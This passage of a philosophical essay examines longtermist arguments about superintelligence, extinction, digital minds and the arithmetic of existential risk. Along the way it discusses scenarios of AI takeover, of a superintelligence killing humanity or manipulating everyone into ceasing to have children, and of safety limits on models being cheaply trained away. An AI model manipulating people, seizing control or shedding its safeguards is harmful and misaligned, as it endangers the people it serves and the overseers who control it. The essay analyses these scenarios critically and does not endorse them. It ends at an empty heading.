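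In "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion", a paper on the "grand challenges" that very rapid progress would bring, MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the view that alignment is all that matters. On that view, a misaligned superintelligence would leave people powerless and an aligned one could solve every remaining problem. They argue that some problems will arrive before there is a superintelligence able to help, and that some early decisions, such as who holds power or who owns resources in space, may be very hard to reverse. For example, if a small group had already used aligned AI to seize a country, good advice from the same AI would come too late.

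Ord has a different reason for not assuming utopia. He thinks humanity has not yet worked out what a good future is. He proposes that people first reduce existential risk to a very low level and then undertake a "long reflection", a patient collective discussion of what to do with their potential. Ord wants people to do this thinking themselves, whereas Bostrom describes a much quicker alternative in his 2003 paper. People unsure how to judge an outcome could ask the superintelligence to estimate what they would have concluded after thinking about it for a very long time.

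Cremer and Kemp doubt that Ord is as neutral as this sounds, since the last chapter of *The Precipice* dwells admiringly on transhumanist expansion into space. They also think his plan is circular. Nobody can tell which risks threaten humanity's potential without knowing what that potential is, yet the plan postpones discussing it until the risks are gone. They concede that this matters much less for extinction, which almost everyone wants to avoid. But it is a problem for disputed cases, because Ord's plan can't be neutral on questions such as whether a permanent halt to technology would be a catastrophe.

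FARSIGHT's *Treacherous Utopia* interviews both Torres and Anders Sandberg, who then worked at Bostrom's institute. Sandberg is an especially useful source because he admits that he probably fits every letter of TESCREAL. He says that nobody knows what lives people may want to live, and concludes that people should keep the future open and prevent extinction, stable totalitarianism and the permanent "lock-in" of one set of values. A superintelligence that imposed a single utopia would fail by this standard, even if transhumanists had devised that utopia.

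Bostrom returned to the subject in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He assumes that technology has solved humanity's practical problems and that people have managed it well, then asks what would give life purpose if machines could do everything better. Because he assumes success in order to examine it, the book isn't evidence that he thinks success is likely. But he now discusses purpose at length, where he had earlier given it only a line about game-playing.

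### An aligned superintelligence in human hands

In *ASI existential risk* (2025), the physicist Michael Nielsen argues that even perfect alignment could end in disaster, because deep knowledge can always serve both good and bad ends. Quantum mechanics led to modern materials and medicine, but it also helped lead to nuclear weapons. A superintelligence would speed up discovery enormously, and one of those discoveries may be a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easily made technology that could kill most or all of humanity.

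An aligned system would refuse to hand over such a recipe. Nielsen replies that other people will want systems with fewer limits, and that limits are easy to remove. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of further training made an openly available model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents. Nielsen had already argued in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023) that the ideas behind a perfectly safe system would help others build unsafe ones. He compared elaborate safety schemes to a soup with 123 ingredients that turns deadly if the cook gets even one wrong. Even if the first kitchen never makes a mistake, one of the hundreds of others using the recipe might.

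Nielsen therefore distinguishes controlling a superintelligence from being safe from it. He expects alignment work to make AI more useful and profitable, which brings dangerous capabilities closer. In his view, other parties will build their own superintelligences unless whoever has the first aligned one gains totalitarian dominance.

Nielsen's argument has two weak points. He acknowledges that nobody knows of a recipe for ruin, and aligned superintelligences could also help with defence, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA or designing vaccines. Nielsen expects such measures to work well in the short term but doubts that institutions can keep up for long. His conclusion therefore depends on how fast capabilities spread and whether attack stays easier than defence, and more alignment research wouldn't settle either question.

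Bostrom hypothesized that such a technology exists and called this the "vulnerable world hypothesis". According to Cremer and Kemp, the protection he proposed includes extreme and ubiquitous surveillance, which an authoritarian state could take over. Life under such surveillance would be very different from the joyful game-playing described in 2003.

### Who makes the assumption

Bostrom came closest to assuming that an aligned superintelligence would bring utopia. In 2003, he thought that a superintelligence with truly philanthropic goals could end most human misery and would keep those goals, though he doubted that designers would get them right. The assumption is also made by people in the AI industry, longtermist or not, who expect a machine that follows their wishes to make them immortal. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against the assumption at length, and Ord and Sandberg want to leave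 the choice of a future open. Researchers who use "alignment" to mean only that a system does what its users intend don't make the assumption either.

The longtermists among them do tend to believe that the best possible futures are vastly better than the present, and that reaching them requires technology that doesn't exist yet. A critic can reject that belief without showing that anyone expects an aligned superintelligence to bring about such a future on its own.

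## Would a future of posthuman or digital people be worth what longtermists say?

When longtermists call the best possible futures vastly better than the present, they are counting lives that have not begun, many of them posthuman or digital. A critic can accept that these lives would be happy but deny, as Torres does, that the world loses anything if they never exist. Torres's classification of the possible views on extinction makes it easy to see where the two sides disagree.

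### Going extinct and being extinct

Torres distinguishes between going extinct, the process of a species dying out, and being extinct, the state that follows. The difference is much like that between dying and being dead. Some people fear only the pain of dying, while others also dread no longer existing.

Nearly everyone agrees that human extinction would be bad if it made people suffer or killed them early against their will. On what Torres calls an equivalence view, these harms are the only reasons extinction would be bad. A catastrophe that killed everyone would therefore be the worst possible only because it would have the most victims, and an extinction that harmed nobody would not be bad at all.

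On a further-loss view, the empty world after extinction is also bad, because of what it lacks. The best-known illustration comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought that going from 99% of humanity dead to 100% would be a far greater loss than going from peace to 99%, because the surviving 1% could rebuild.

Pro-extinctionists think a world without people would be better than one with them. Some, like the philosopher David Benatar, believe coming into existence is always a harm. Others point to how much people suffer, or to the harm they do to other species. Almost all of them rule out killing anyone and instead recommend having no children.

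Further-loss views vary more than one would expect from the debate over longtermism. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler regrets that singing, friendships and jokes would disappear with humanity. Others regret that nobody would finish the work of science or remember the dead. A modest human population on Earth could prevent all of these losses without any digital people. Torres, an equivalence theorist "with some qualifications", admits to some sympathy for such views.

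### A machine that kills and a machine that persuades

Torres applies the three positions to superintelligence. In one case, it kills everyone. In another, it convinces everyone that Benatar is right, so people stop having children and the species dies out over about 120 years.

| View | It kills everyone | It persuades everyone to stop having children |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Very bad, because of the suffering and more than eight billion early deaths | Not bad, if people choose freely and nobody suffers |
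| Further-loss | Very bad, often more for what never happens afterwards than for the deaths | Still very bad |
| Pro-extinctionist | The killing is very bad, but the empty world is an improvement | Very good |

The views differ most sharply about persuasion. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, wrote that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes", while an equivalence theorist would see it as only many people making a private decision.

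That verdict depends on the decision being free. Torres introduces the case with a machine that has a superhuman talent for social manipulation, then assumes it uses only good arguments. If a real machine talked eight billion people out of having children, it would be very hard to know whether it had used good arguments or manipulation. The last generations might also be miserable. Benatar himself thinks their lives could be so bad that some births would be justified to soften the decline, and an equivalence theorist has to count that misery.

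Suppose a superintelligent AI killed everyone instantly, without warning or pain. Epicurus held that death can't harm the person who dies, and an equivalence theorist who agreed with him would struggle to say what was wrong with this outcome. Torres accepts that the verdict may depend on whether Epicurus was right. Most people reject his view, so they can still call the outcome a disaster.

### The total view and its rival

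Longtermism's largest estimates of the harm of extinction come from the total view, which counts every happy life that extinction prevents as a loss. The main alternative is the person-affecting view, on which an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, a 2020 paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan for it: "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people." People who never exist cannot be worse off, so failing to create them does not harm them.

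Parfit found the most famous problem with the total view, which implies that for any population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives, some much larger population would be better even if its members had lives "barely worth living" (Ryberg 2019, *Repugnant Conclusion*). If ten billion people have 100 units of wellbeing each, their total is a trillion. A population of 100 trillion people with a hundredth of a unit each has the same total, so adding one more such person would make it better than the first population on this view.

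More than thirty years after he named this the repugnant conclusion, Parfit (2016) was still trying to avoid it. He defended a form of "lexical superiority", the idea that some goods are so much better than others that no quantity of the lesser ones can make up for losing them. But Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, note that formal proofs show that avoiding the conclusion requires rejecting some other plausible principle.

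Avital Balwit, a longtermist who answered Torres at length in 2021, made the related point that every theory of population has strange implications, so a strange implication can't by itself refute any one of them. That is fair, but it is also a reason not to stake very much on the total view.

The person-affecting view has difficulty explaining why people should avoid creating miserable lives. Suppose a couple know that any child they conceive will live for a few years in agony and then die. Nearly everyone thinks they have a strong reason not to conceive. But if they don't conceive, no child is better off as a result, and the view counts only effects on particular people. A defender can reply that existence would be bad for the child who suffered. But then it is hard to see why existence can't be good for a happy child, which would be a reason to create happy people after all.

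Some philosophers accept the asymmetry, holding that creating miserable lives is wrong and creating happy ones is optional. Shulman and Bostrom describe a variant in which the future must at least contain more happiness than suffering. Anyone who holds that variant and expects a lot of suffering has a reason to create happy digital minds to offset it, which is close to what the person-affecting view was meant to avoid.

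The strict version also gives an odd result on climate change, a problem Torres accuses longtermists of neglecting. Climate policy alters how people travel, work and meet, and therefore which children they have. After a century or two, the people alive under one policy would mostly be different individuals from those alive under another, so emissions would have made hardly any of them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Shulman and Bostrom's paper concludes that on a strict person-affecting view there is no moral reason to protect future generations from warming. Torres doesn't have to go that far, because one can want the future to go well for whoever lives in it without thinking it would be a loss if no one did.

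In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) try to persuade people who hold that milder position. They concede that on a person-affecting approach, premature extinction is "in itself at worst neutral", but argue that superintelligence is different from an asteroid. A machine that seized power, or a dictator who used one to make his rule permanent, might go on to settle space with a huge workforce. The population would be large with or without such a takeover, so work on AI safety would affect how good those lives were, and one can value that without accepting the total view.

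This is a good reply to a critic who thinks the whole longtermist case for AI safety rests on the total view. But it depends on comparing populations made up of different individuals, which some person-affecting theorists refuse to do. Greaves and MacAskill call that refusal implausible. The workforce might also consist almost entirely of AIs, and then the reply works only if those AIs could have good or bad lives. If a superintelligence killed everyone and then ran unconscious factories, there would be no later population to help, and a person-affecting theorist would count only the harm to the people killed.

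### Would digital people have good lives?

Greaves and MacAskill say that the leading theories in the philosophy of mind support the idea that consciousness is not essentially biological. Shulman and Bostrom consider how well off conscious programs could be, and use "super-beneficiary" to mean a being that gets far more wellbeing than a human from the same resources. A digital mind could be cheap to run and could think much faster than a person, fitting more experience into each hour. Its designers could give it pleasures beyond the human range, or wants that are easy to satisfy.

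The argument doesn't rely on pleasure alone. Some philosophers think a good life also requires goods like friendship and achievement, and a digital mind might sustain more friendships for longer, or pursue elaborate projects without becoming discouraged. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that super-beneficiaries are possible on most popular accounts of wellbeing.

If the programs felt nothing, however, a galaxy full of them would add nothing to total happiness, even if they acted happy. If they suffered, the result would be a catastrophe, because the features that could make digital minds so happy could also make them extremely miserable. Shulman and Bostrom want safeguards against that, even if they require some sacrifice from humans. A utilitarian who is unsure whether digital minds are conscious therefore has a strong reason to keep humans around, at least until the question is settled.

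### Who counts as human?

Part of the disagreement is over the meaning of "human". Greaves and MacAskill say in a footnote that they use the word for *Homo sapiens* and for any descendants of at least comparable moral status, "even if they are non-biological". Torres points out that under this definition, if a superintelligence killed every member of our species and counted as such a descendant, human extinction would not have occurred. Two people can therefore agree that humanity must avoid extinction even if one of them is working to replace our species.

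The definition is less sinister than this makes it sound. Greaves and MacAskill use it to estimate how many future lives there could be, and it doesn't excuse killing anyone. They also consider a machine takeover that eliminates or permanently suppresses people a catastrophe worth spending heavily to prevent, even though they expect vast numbers of beings to exist in such a future. But Torres is right about public debate. Most people who hear a warning about human extinction will assume it means their own species, so a longtermist who means something broader ought to say so.

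Torres's own position has a different problem. Suppose that over several centuries everyone freely chose to become digital, until no biological humans remained, and nobody suffered or died against their will. An equivalence theorist would have no grounds for calling this result bad. Torres could doubt that the choices were really free, but any other objection to the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* places some value on the species itself, which is a further-loss view.

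### Hendrycks on replacement

Hendrycks's essay for AI Frontiers is aimed at total utilitarians, who think the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing. He argues that if AIs could be happier than people and far more numerous, a total utilitarian should want resources to go to them, even if humans go without.

He doesn't quote the passage in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that best supports him. Shulman and Bostrom write that once super-beneficiaries exist, the "simple utilitarian" answer is to give them everything and "let humanity perish if we are no longer instrumentally useful". They immediately add that many ethical views reject any such obligation. They then suggest a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%, which a total utilitarian would consider almost as good as giving the AIs everything.

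Hendrycks calls the human share a "terrarium", but it would be large. By Greaves and MacAskill's figures, settling the solar system would give civilisation over two billion times as much solar power as it has access to now, so even 0.01% of that would be 200,000 times today's amount. His better point is that nobody can control the outcome precisely enough to guarantee the split. Shulman and Bostrom themselves say the greater challenge is to keep one side from trampling the other.

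Hendrycks's evidence about the industry is uneven. He cites Andrew Critch, a Berkeley researcher, who estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior, and about 5% because it would be fitter to survive. These are one researcher's estimates, and a person can think AI morally superior without being a utilitarian or a longtermist. Hendrycks also lists friendships and marriages between company staff and prominent effective altruists, but these are little evidence of what any of them would do.

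Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, said that if humans were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, their extinction "would be OK". Hendrycks classes Sutton with the accelerationists, who want more intelligence and energy use rather than more happiness. He also cites a utilitarian, Matthew Adelstein, who has argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs" because they would be more likely than humans to get the important moral questions right.

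Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the utilitarians at AI companies would endorse human extinction, but he worries that some might risk it. In one speculative scenario, the public votes to keep humans in charge of society permanently. A utilitarian who thinks this will deprive the universe of an immense amount of happiness might be tempted to release AIs capable of taking over, despite some risk that humanity won't survive.

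The essay got a mixed reception on the Effective Altruism Forum. In *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, the person who shared it did so without agreeing with its conclusions, but praised it as well informed and said effective altruists needed to be ready to answer it. One commenter replied that effective altruists are almost obsessively worried about extinction, and that a utilitarian could favour human survival because AIs might feel nothing, suffer, or fail to build a good future.

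Another commenter pointed out that wanting happy successors is no reason to build superintelligence carelessly, because a misaligned one would pursue its own arbitrary goals instead of anybody's wellbeing. That is a good argument against rushing. It is less reassuring about what utilitarians would do if alignment worked and the AIs were reliably happy, since most of the utilitarian reasons for keeping humans in charge would then be gone.

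The sharpest complaint on the forum was that Hendrycks treats impartiality as mistaken because he dislikes its conclusions, a reason slave owners could also have given for rejecting it.

### Eigenism

Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, makes a fuller case against impartiality and proposes an alternative. An agent should add up everyone's wellbeing, but weight each individual's by how closely that individual is connected to the agent:

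S = Σ cᵢ × wᵢ

Here wᵢ is an individual's wellbeing and cᵢ is the connection. The formula describes pure selfishness if cᵢ is 1 for oneself and 0 for everyone else, and utilitarianism if cᵢ is 1 for every sentient being. Hendrycks wants something in between, so that parents may save their own child before two strangers.

To measure connection, Hendrycks treats a person's identity as a collection of pieces of information, such as memories, values and skills, and splits the credit for each piece equally among everyone who carries it. Two spouses who alone share a memory each get half the credit for it, while a belief shared by a billion people gives each of them a billionth. A hundred trillion interchangeable AIs would have to divide the credit for whatever they had in common with humanity, so adding more of them would achieve almost nothing and would dilute the weight of the people already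 there. Hendrycks uses this rule to avoid endorsing the replacement of humans by a vast population of barely happy machines.

In *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, criticizes the credit-splitting rule. Under this rule, making a million copies of someone who is being tortured, and torturing them all, adds hardly any badness, because the copies share a single person's weight. The rule also makes Eigenism behave like an average. If everyone has a wellbeing of −10, adding an equally large and equally connected population at −8 raises the average to −9, so the theory implies that the change is an improvement, even though twice as many people are miserable.

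The weights are just as hard to accept. Adelstein reports that, by Hendrycks's rough estimates, people should care about themselves around 360 billion times more than about a foreign stranger. A commenter on the forum found that the family dog gets about 75% of the weight of all strangers from other cultures combined. Hendrycks presents the estimates as illustrative, but a small correction wouldn't make them plausible.

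Eigenism doesn't reliably put humans first, either. An AI that had worked beside someone for years could count for more than a person on another continent. Hendrycks accepts that AIs can join a community this way and wants them to do so gradually. Shulman and Bostrom had already noted that people who favour those closest to them may come to favour AI colleagues over distant people.

None of this refutes the simpler idea that people may give special weight to their own families or their own species. Hendrycks himself says better measures of connection may exist, and nobody needs the credit-splitting rule to prefer human survival. Shulman and Bostrom note that states already favour their own citizens over needier foreigners, and also warn that people have used similar reasoning to justify oppressing other groups of humans.

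### What longtermists would refuse to do

Balwit objects mainly to the claim that longtermism is utilitarianism under another name. Balwit is not a utilitarian and says that Bostrom isn't one either. Torres quoted Bostrom as saying that reducing existential risk should be priorities one to four, but left out the sentence's opening words, "For standard utilitarians". Bostrom was working out what follows from utilitarianism, as philosophers often do with theories they don't hold.

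Balwit also defends the idea that extinction involves a loss beyond the harm to people already alive. If everyone on Earth turned out to be sterile, people who had wanted children would grieve, but Balwit thinks it would also be bad that nobody would be left to hear music or laugh at a joke. Many people who have never heard of the total view would agree.

Balwit's weakest argument on whether longtermism could justify atrocities is about longtermists' character. They tend to give to charity and many avoid meat, but that doesn't guarantee how people who adopt the idea later will behave. Balwit grants that it is an open question whether longtermism is more prone to such abuse than other ideologies. Stronger evidence is that longtermists have published warnings against doing harm for good ends and against trusting expected-value calculations too far.

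Greaves and MacAskill argue that any long-term benefits of the French Revolution would not justify the guillotine. In their view, prohibitions on acts like mass killing are absolute or close to it, and there is almost always another way to achieve a similar amount of long-term good.

A prohibition that is only "close to" absolute gives way once enough is at stake, and someone who believes the future could contain trillions of trillions of happy lives can always claim that it is. Only making the prohibition absolute, or limiting how much those future lives can count, would stop the calculation from overriding it. The second reason is sensible advice, but it wouldn't help in Hendrycks's scenario, where the utilitarian believes there is no other way.

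Balwit also points to moral uncertainty, the practice of giving some weight to several ethical theories at once. This would normally restrain a utilitarian, but the result depends on how the theories are weighed. Shulman and Bostrom observe that under some methods, a person should spend everything on super-beneficiaries even while thinking this is probably not the best use of the resources. They find it more plausible to set some resources aside for existing humans.

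## Does the arithmetic of an enormous future hold up?

On the total view, a happy life in the distant future adds as much value as a happy life now. To conclude that preventing extinction is more important than relieving poverty, a longtermist also has to estimate how many future lives there could be and how much a given effort would raise the chance that they exist. David Thorstad grants the total view for the sake of argument, but thinks these estimates are often too high by many orders of magnitude.

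### Where the numbers come from

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) calculated how many people the Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, could support. He estimated that it contains 10¹³ stars. He assumed that a planet-sized computer could use each star's energy to perform 10⁴² operations per second, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations per second. The supercluster could then run 10³⁸ minds at once. For readers who doubt that people could live inside computers, he also calculated that it could support 10²³ biological humans, assuming ten billion around each star.

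Even by the lower figure, every second of delay in settling the supercluster means losing more than ten trillion potential lives. Bostrom still concludes that total utilitarians should always choose safety over speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years wastes at most about 1% of the time available. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point would therefore justify an even longer delay. This is an argument for patience, and critics who blame longtermism for the rush to build AI have to answer it.

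The largest figure, 10⁵⁸ lives, comes from a passage in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, reproduced in the LessWrong post *Nick Bostrom how big is the cosmic endowment*. It covers every star that fast, self-copying probes could reach before the expansion of the universe puts the rest out of range. Bostrom also assumes that computers capture most of each star's energy for as long as the star shines, that simulated people have rich and happy lives, and that there are no aliens in the way. To allow for aliens, one commenter said to "divide by 1000 or something", which would still leave 10⁵⁵ lives. Another doubted that anyone can count such lives, because digital beings might be so unlike people that a "human life" is the wrong unit.

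With numbers this large, almost any reduction in risk seems worthwhile. If 10⁵⁸ lives are at stake, lowering the chance of extinction by one in 10⁴⁸ saves ten billion lives in expectation, more than are alive today. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom made the same point with a much smaller future, in which a billion people live on Earth for a billion years. That future contains 10¹⁶ lives, so cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point saves a hundred million lives in expectation.

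Greaves and MacAskill compare such efforts with charity. Insecticide-treated bed nets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. For AI, they assume at least a 0.1% chance of catastrophe this century, and that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. They use three estimates of the number of future lives, and these are the lives that $100 would save in expectation:

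| Expected future lives | AI safety | Pandemic preparedness | Further asteroid detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (main estimate) | 1 trillion | 200 million | 300,000 |
| 10¹⁸ (low) | 1 million | 200 | 0.3 |
| 10¹⁴ (restricted) | 100 | 0.02 | 0.00003 |

Under the restricted estimate, which leaves out space settlement and digital people, only AI safety work is more cost-effective than bed nets. AI safety work also has the weakest evidence. Astronomers have counted asteroids, but Greaves and MacAskill say there is "no hard quantitative evidence" on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work.

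### Thorstad's model

Thorstad's paper *High risk, low reward* starts from a simple model that he credits to Ord. Each century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and each century carries the same risk of extinction, r. The chance of surviving this century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving this one and the next is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

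At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose somebody removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later centuries as they were. The chance of surviving this century goes up by f × r. Surviving it is worth v/r, which includes this century and everything that might follow. So the gain is

f × r × v/r = f × v

The level of risk cancels out because a higher risk means more danger to remove but also less future to protect. If the risk per century, r, is 0.2 and the fraction of this century's risk removed, f, is 0.1, the chance of surviving this century rises from 80% to 82%. The future is worth 5v if humanity survives, where v is the value of one century, so the extra two percentage points are worth 0.1v. The gain would be the same if r were 0.02. Even removing all of this century's risk would gain only one century's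 worth of value.

A tenth of a century's value is still a lot, since it could mean a billion lives. But the model assigns far less value to efforts with a tiny chance of success. If each century contains ten billion lives, removing a trillionth of this century's risk saves a hundredth of a life.

Thorstad tries several changes to the model. If the value of each century grows in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 0.5v at 20% risk. If value grows with the square of that number, the cut is worth 4.5v, although at 0.2% risk it would be worth almost 50,000v. Cutting the risk by 10% in every future century, which nobody knows how to do, gains only five-ninths of v at 20% risk. In each case, the higher the estimated risk, the less it is worth to reduce it by a given fraction.

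Thorstad's model weakens the astronomical numbers more than it weakens the case for AI safety. With ten billion lives per century and a 20% risk in each, Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions about AI imply that $100 saves 0.05 lives rather than 100 lives, which is still twice as many as bed nets save. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is Ord's 1 in 10 instead of their 0.1%, the figure rises to 5 lives. Someone as worried as Ord could therefore reject the large numbers in *Astronomical Waste* and still put AI safety ahead of bed nets, provided that $1 billion would remove 1% of the danger. Thorstad accepts that some work on existential risk may be worth funding just for its benefits to people alive today.

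### The time of perils

The expected future is astronomically large only if existential risk falls. The time of perils hypothesis, often credited to the astronomer Carl Sagan, is that this risk is high now but will drop to a very low level and stay there if humanity survives the present period.

Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000, in every later one. Surviving this century is now worth about 10,000 centuries instead of five. Removing a tenth of this century's risk still raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, but the gain is

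f × r × v/0.0001 = 0.1 × 0.2 × 10,000v = 200v

That is 2,000 times the earlier 0.1v, for exactly the same reduction in risk. Thorstad's formula also shows how the gain depends on how long the danger lasts:

| Later risk per century | 1 century of peril | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2v | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
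| 1 in 1,000 | 20v | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 1 in 10,000 | 200v | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

So the danger must be short and the safety afterwards nearly complete. Thorstad gives the example of someone with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving it. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

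People who think the risk is high usually blame powerful technology, and future technology will be more powerful still. Thorstad considers three explanations for why the risk would fall anyway and finds none convincing.

Ord hopes humanity will grow wiser, acquiring virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that unity can't help enough. If all countries merged into one actor, a government that now represents 5% of the world's people would have only twenty times as many people to care about. For China and India, which each have more than 15%, the increase would be less than sevenfold.

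Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they spend more on safety and the risk of extinction eventually approaches zero. But his model treats consumption as the source of the danger, whereas most people who fear extinction blame advances in AI and biology. It also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, while those same people complain that societies don't.

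The third explanation is that humanity will spread to other planets. That would protect it from asteroids, but Thorstad doubts that a superintelligence in control of Earth would be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists". Rendall (2024) criticizes Thorstad in *Space settlement and the time of perils* but shares some of his pessimism, suspecting that humanity is doomed in the long run without "a real game-changer".

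### Threat and cure

Many longtermists think AI could end the time of perils. Bostrom suggested in 2014 that a superintelligence might bring civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks. Thorstad mentions this argument in a footnote of *High risk, low reward* but doesn't answer it, saying that the questions it raises are too difficult for one paper. He has challenged the arguments that machines will take over, but his case against the time of perils doesn't address the explanation that matters most to longtermists who work on AI.

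The view that superintelligence is both the greatest danger and a way to prevent the others depends on two forecasts. The first is that badly designed superintelligence is likely to cause a catastrophe. The second is that well-designed superintelligence would cut the total risk from about 1 in 5 to something like 1 in 10,000 per century and keep it there for thousands of years. Ord puts today's natural risks alone at about 1 in 10,000, so a superintelligence would have to eliminate nearly all the risk from people and machines, including the risk of its own failure.

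If AI can make a good future permanent, a dictator could use it to make a terrible one permanent too. Greaves and MacAskill point out that he could eventually hand society over to a superintelligence that shares his goals, can copy itself and never ages.

The time of perils hypothesis can matter even to someone who doubts it. Someone who gives the 200v version a 10% chance, and otherwise accepts the simple model, should value the cut in risk at about 20v. Thorstad argues that the hypothesis lacks good support, but it would have to be very unlikely to stop affecting the result. But the most extreme versions of the hypothesis also get the most weight in the calculation. If risk fell to 1 in 100 million per century, the same cut would be worth two million centuries, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of that would add another 200v.

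### Three mistakes in the moral mathematics

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, criticises particular calculations, beginning with Bostrom's claim about a millionth of a percentage point. That claim treats the risk over a billion years as a single number. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk in each century must be below about two in a million. Ord's estimate for this century is around 100,000 times higher. The reduction Bostrom presents as tiny therefore requires an enormous improvement in safety, most of which future generations would have to achieve.

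A believer in the time of perils can reply that most of the danger comes now, so reducing it does raise the chance of reaching the distant future. That reply works only if later risk becomes extraordinarily low. Even at a risk of 1 in 10,000 per century, humanity would last about a million years on average, a thousandth of the billion years Bostrom's argument needs.

The second mistake is to ignore other dangers. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated in 2017 that spending $250 billion would reduce the risk of an extinction-level pandemic by 1%. In one of their models, this costs $18 to $50 per year of life saved. But humanity could survive a pandemic and still go extinct for another reason. Thorstad finds that the cost rises to $7,100 to $20,000 if total existential risk is 20% per century, and to $35,000 to $100,000 if the spending reduces pandemic risk only in this century.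 The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

This correction should weaken the case for AI safety less than the case for pandemic preparedness. In the simple model, the benefit of removing 1% of one danger this century is proportional to that danger's share of the total risk. Extinction-level pandemics make up less than 0.1% of the total risk in the pandemic model above, while AI makes up 60% of the total in Ord's estimates.

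Thorstad's third complaint is that longtermists often ask how many people a planet or galaxy could support, when the relevant question is how many are likely to live there. MacAskill has pictured a future of five million groups of ten billion people each. The demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, there will be only two or three such groups, even if no catastrophe happens. Projections that far ahead are very uncertain, as Thorstad acknowledges, but so is the assumption that people will fill all the available space.

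Thorstad also tests a model by Christian Tarsney in which humanity spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light. In that model, longtermist spending beats global health spending if the risk of extinction is below about 1.3% per century. When Thorstad adds a thousand-year stop at each new planet, long enough for the settlement to grow crowded, the threshold falls to about 0.15%.

Very rapid growth could still produce astronomical numbers without a time of perils. By Thorstad's figures, at 20% risk per century, a fully settled solar system would hold 4 × 10¹⁹ future lives in expectation, a billion times as many as Earth. Those figures assume that the solar system is full from the start. If filling it took ten centuries, humanity would have an 11% chance of surviving that long, and the expected number would still be above 10¹⁸. Human populations seem unlikely to grow that fast. Thorstad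 notes that digital populations designed to expand might, in which case people who want the largest possible population might put the safety of digital minds ahead of that of humans. He leaves readers to judge this implication.

Whether populations recover from disasters affects how extinction compares with smaller catastrophes. In *Summary thread*, a forum discussion of the 2025 collection *Essays on Longtermism*, a contributor to the book summarises a chapter written with the economist Maya Eden. Suppose a catastrophe kills 10% of humanity and the population never recovers, so that every later generation is 10% smaller. The loss of future lives is then a tenth of what extinction would cause. If the catastrophe is also more than ten times as likely as extinction, it is the bigger threat to the future. Extinction therefore gets special priority only if populations tend to recover. Even for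 a pandemic that leaves buildings and machinery intact, only one of the chapter's three population models clearly predicts a recovery. If the other models are right, the usual longtermist reason for ranking AI so far above nuclear war is much weaker.

### Can anyone foresee the effects?

The cluelessness objection is that nobody can tell whether an action will make the distant future better or worse. Thorstad imagines a driver who accidentally kills the woman who would have founded a world government, or perhaps her chief opponent.

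Greaves and MacAskill accept that everyday choices have huge, unpredictable consequences, but they think these cancel out in expectation because there is no reason to expect good ones more than bad ones. They argue that funding AI safety is different because it has an intended effect, and they call it "overly pessimistic" to think such work is as likely to backfire as to succeed. They also say extinction has unusually predictable long-run effects, since a species that has died out almost certainly won't evolve again.

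The last point is convincing, but it doesn't show which actions prevent extinction. Michael Nielsen argues that alignment research makes AI more useful and so speeds up dangerous capabilities, which is a specific reason to worry that safety research could backfire. Greaves and MacAskill's 2021 list of organisations doing safety research includes teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which also build some of the most powerful AI. A donor can reasonably think that such teams help on balance, but not just because they have good intentions.

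The estimates could also leave out considerations that nobody has thought of yet. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of a medieval longtermist who never imagined the scientific revolution and might have tried to help the future by spreading Christianity, perhaps violently. They reply that people can leave room in their estimates for unknown possibilities, and that acting on the best available information is still rational. Thorstad is less reassured, arguing that if longtermists overlooked three factors that changed their results by orders of magnitude, they have probably overlooked others.

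Greaves and MacAskill concede that their probabilities are partly arbitrary, but say their conclusion survives any reasonable choice. In their example, AI safety does worse than bed nets if there are only 10¹⁴ future lives, the chance of AI catastrophe is 0.001%, and spending $1 billion removes just 0.001% of that risk. They find this combination unreasonable. But Thorstad's simple model, with a constant 20% risk per century, gives about 2,000 times fewer future lives, so their figure for future lives isn't pessimistic enough to settle the matter.

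### Should tiny probabilities decide?

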